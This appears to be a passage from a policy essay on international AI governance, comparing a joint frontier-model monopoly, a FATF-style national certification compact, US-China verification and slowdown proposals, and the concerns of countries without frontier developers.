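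Governments could also build frontier models together and forbid anyone else to do so. In 1946 the United States proposed something similar for nuclear energy, with an international authority in charge of all dangerous activities, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) think the idea deserves another look because a monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring, though states would give up some sovereignty. Any large training run outside the joint project would break the rules, so inspectors would not have to work out what it was for. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider it too soon to say whether a monopoly, a non-proliferation treaty or a system of verified limits is most feasible. Belfield suggests starting with a partnership between the United States and its allies, but China would have little reason to stop its own projects if it could not join.

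A compact that certifies countries would demand less. *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (Trager, 2026), a Greek translation of a Foreign Affairs article, models it on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering. The G7 created FATF in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. FATF assesses whether each country's laws and regulators do their job, rather than sending inspectors into banks, and puts countries that fall short on a grey or black list. Banks avoid the listed countries because a mistake there could cost them billions in fines. Membership has grown from 16 to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply the standards.

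An international AI body would certify countries whose laws require outside evaluations, incident reports and close supervision of recursive self-improvement. Members could refuse to sell chips, cloud services or chipmaking equipment to uncertified countries. The Netherlands, for instance, could withhold its lithography machines. Trager thinks governments could set up such a body within months, because they would not need a treaty and could check each other's laws by reading them.

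An assessor should take several real incidents and ask whether each country's officials would have heard about them, and how soon. Reading the laws would not be enough. California has a law on reporting AI incidents, but a state official concluded that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet its threshold. The United States might do badly in this exercise because it has no federal law on frontier models. If it did, the other members would have to decide whether to restrict trade with the country that designs most of their chips. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that the two countries could still agree on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Wagman helped to design and evaluate the FATF's standards, and in a separate article in Fortune (2026) calls that system "far from perfect" but says it has changed behaviour on a large scale.

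Many Chinese and American experts expect much less. The expert quoted by aisafetychina calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and prefers narrow steps such as joint exercises and technical exchanges on testing. Such steps need little verification. Each side can judge the channel by whether warnings arrive before the incident appears in the news and whether the details are true.

Some analysts think the United States could slow down without an agreement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held each new model back for another six months, Chinese companies would also wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. By contrast, josefely (2026) argues in *How could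 the US and China verifiably slow AI?* that a slowdown by one country alone does not work. A short delay could test whether Chinese progress slows when American releases do, at modest risk. A long delay would be a gamble because the estimate is uncertain.

### Countries outside the leading group

Most countries have no frontier developer, and the UN panel notes that many depend on AI systems they cannot build, inspect or audit. If the leading powers reached an agreement among themselves, they would be defining harm for these countries too. A treaty about bioweapons and loss of control would not address the concerns of a government that mainly fears losing call-centre jobs or access to a model its hospitals rely on.

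The United Nations includes these countries, but McNeil (2026) argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* that a scientific mandate does not make its choices neutral, because deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity is a political judgement. McNeil adds that the UN's plans to spread AI rely on investment by the same large companies whose power the panel warns about. A country could end up with more data centres and still depend on these companies as much as before.

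Entry conditions can exclude countries even when the rules are the same for everyone. AISI's budget is about $80 million a year, roughly eight times what the United States gives its equivalent body. That would be 4% of the budget of a government that spends $2 billion a year. If certification required an institute like AISI, poor countries would fail because of the cost, whatever their companies were doing. The FATF's lists have a similar effect, since banks often stop doing business with everyone in a listed country, including people who have never laundered money.

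In *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, Palacio (2026) argues that a framework will be legitimate only if middle powers and developing economies have a voice in it. Representation would help, but it doesn't answer the practical objections. A certifying body could let several small countries share one regulator, and exempt those with too few chips to train large models. It could also require members to give notice and a hearing before they cut off a country's access to models or chips. Without that protection, a country that gave up training its own models would depend entirely on the goodwill of the states that still train them.
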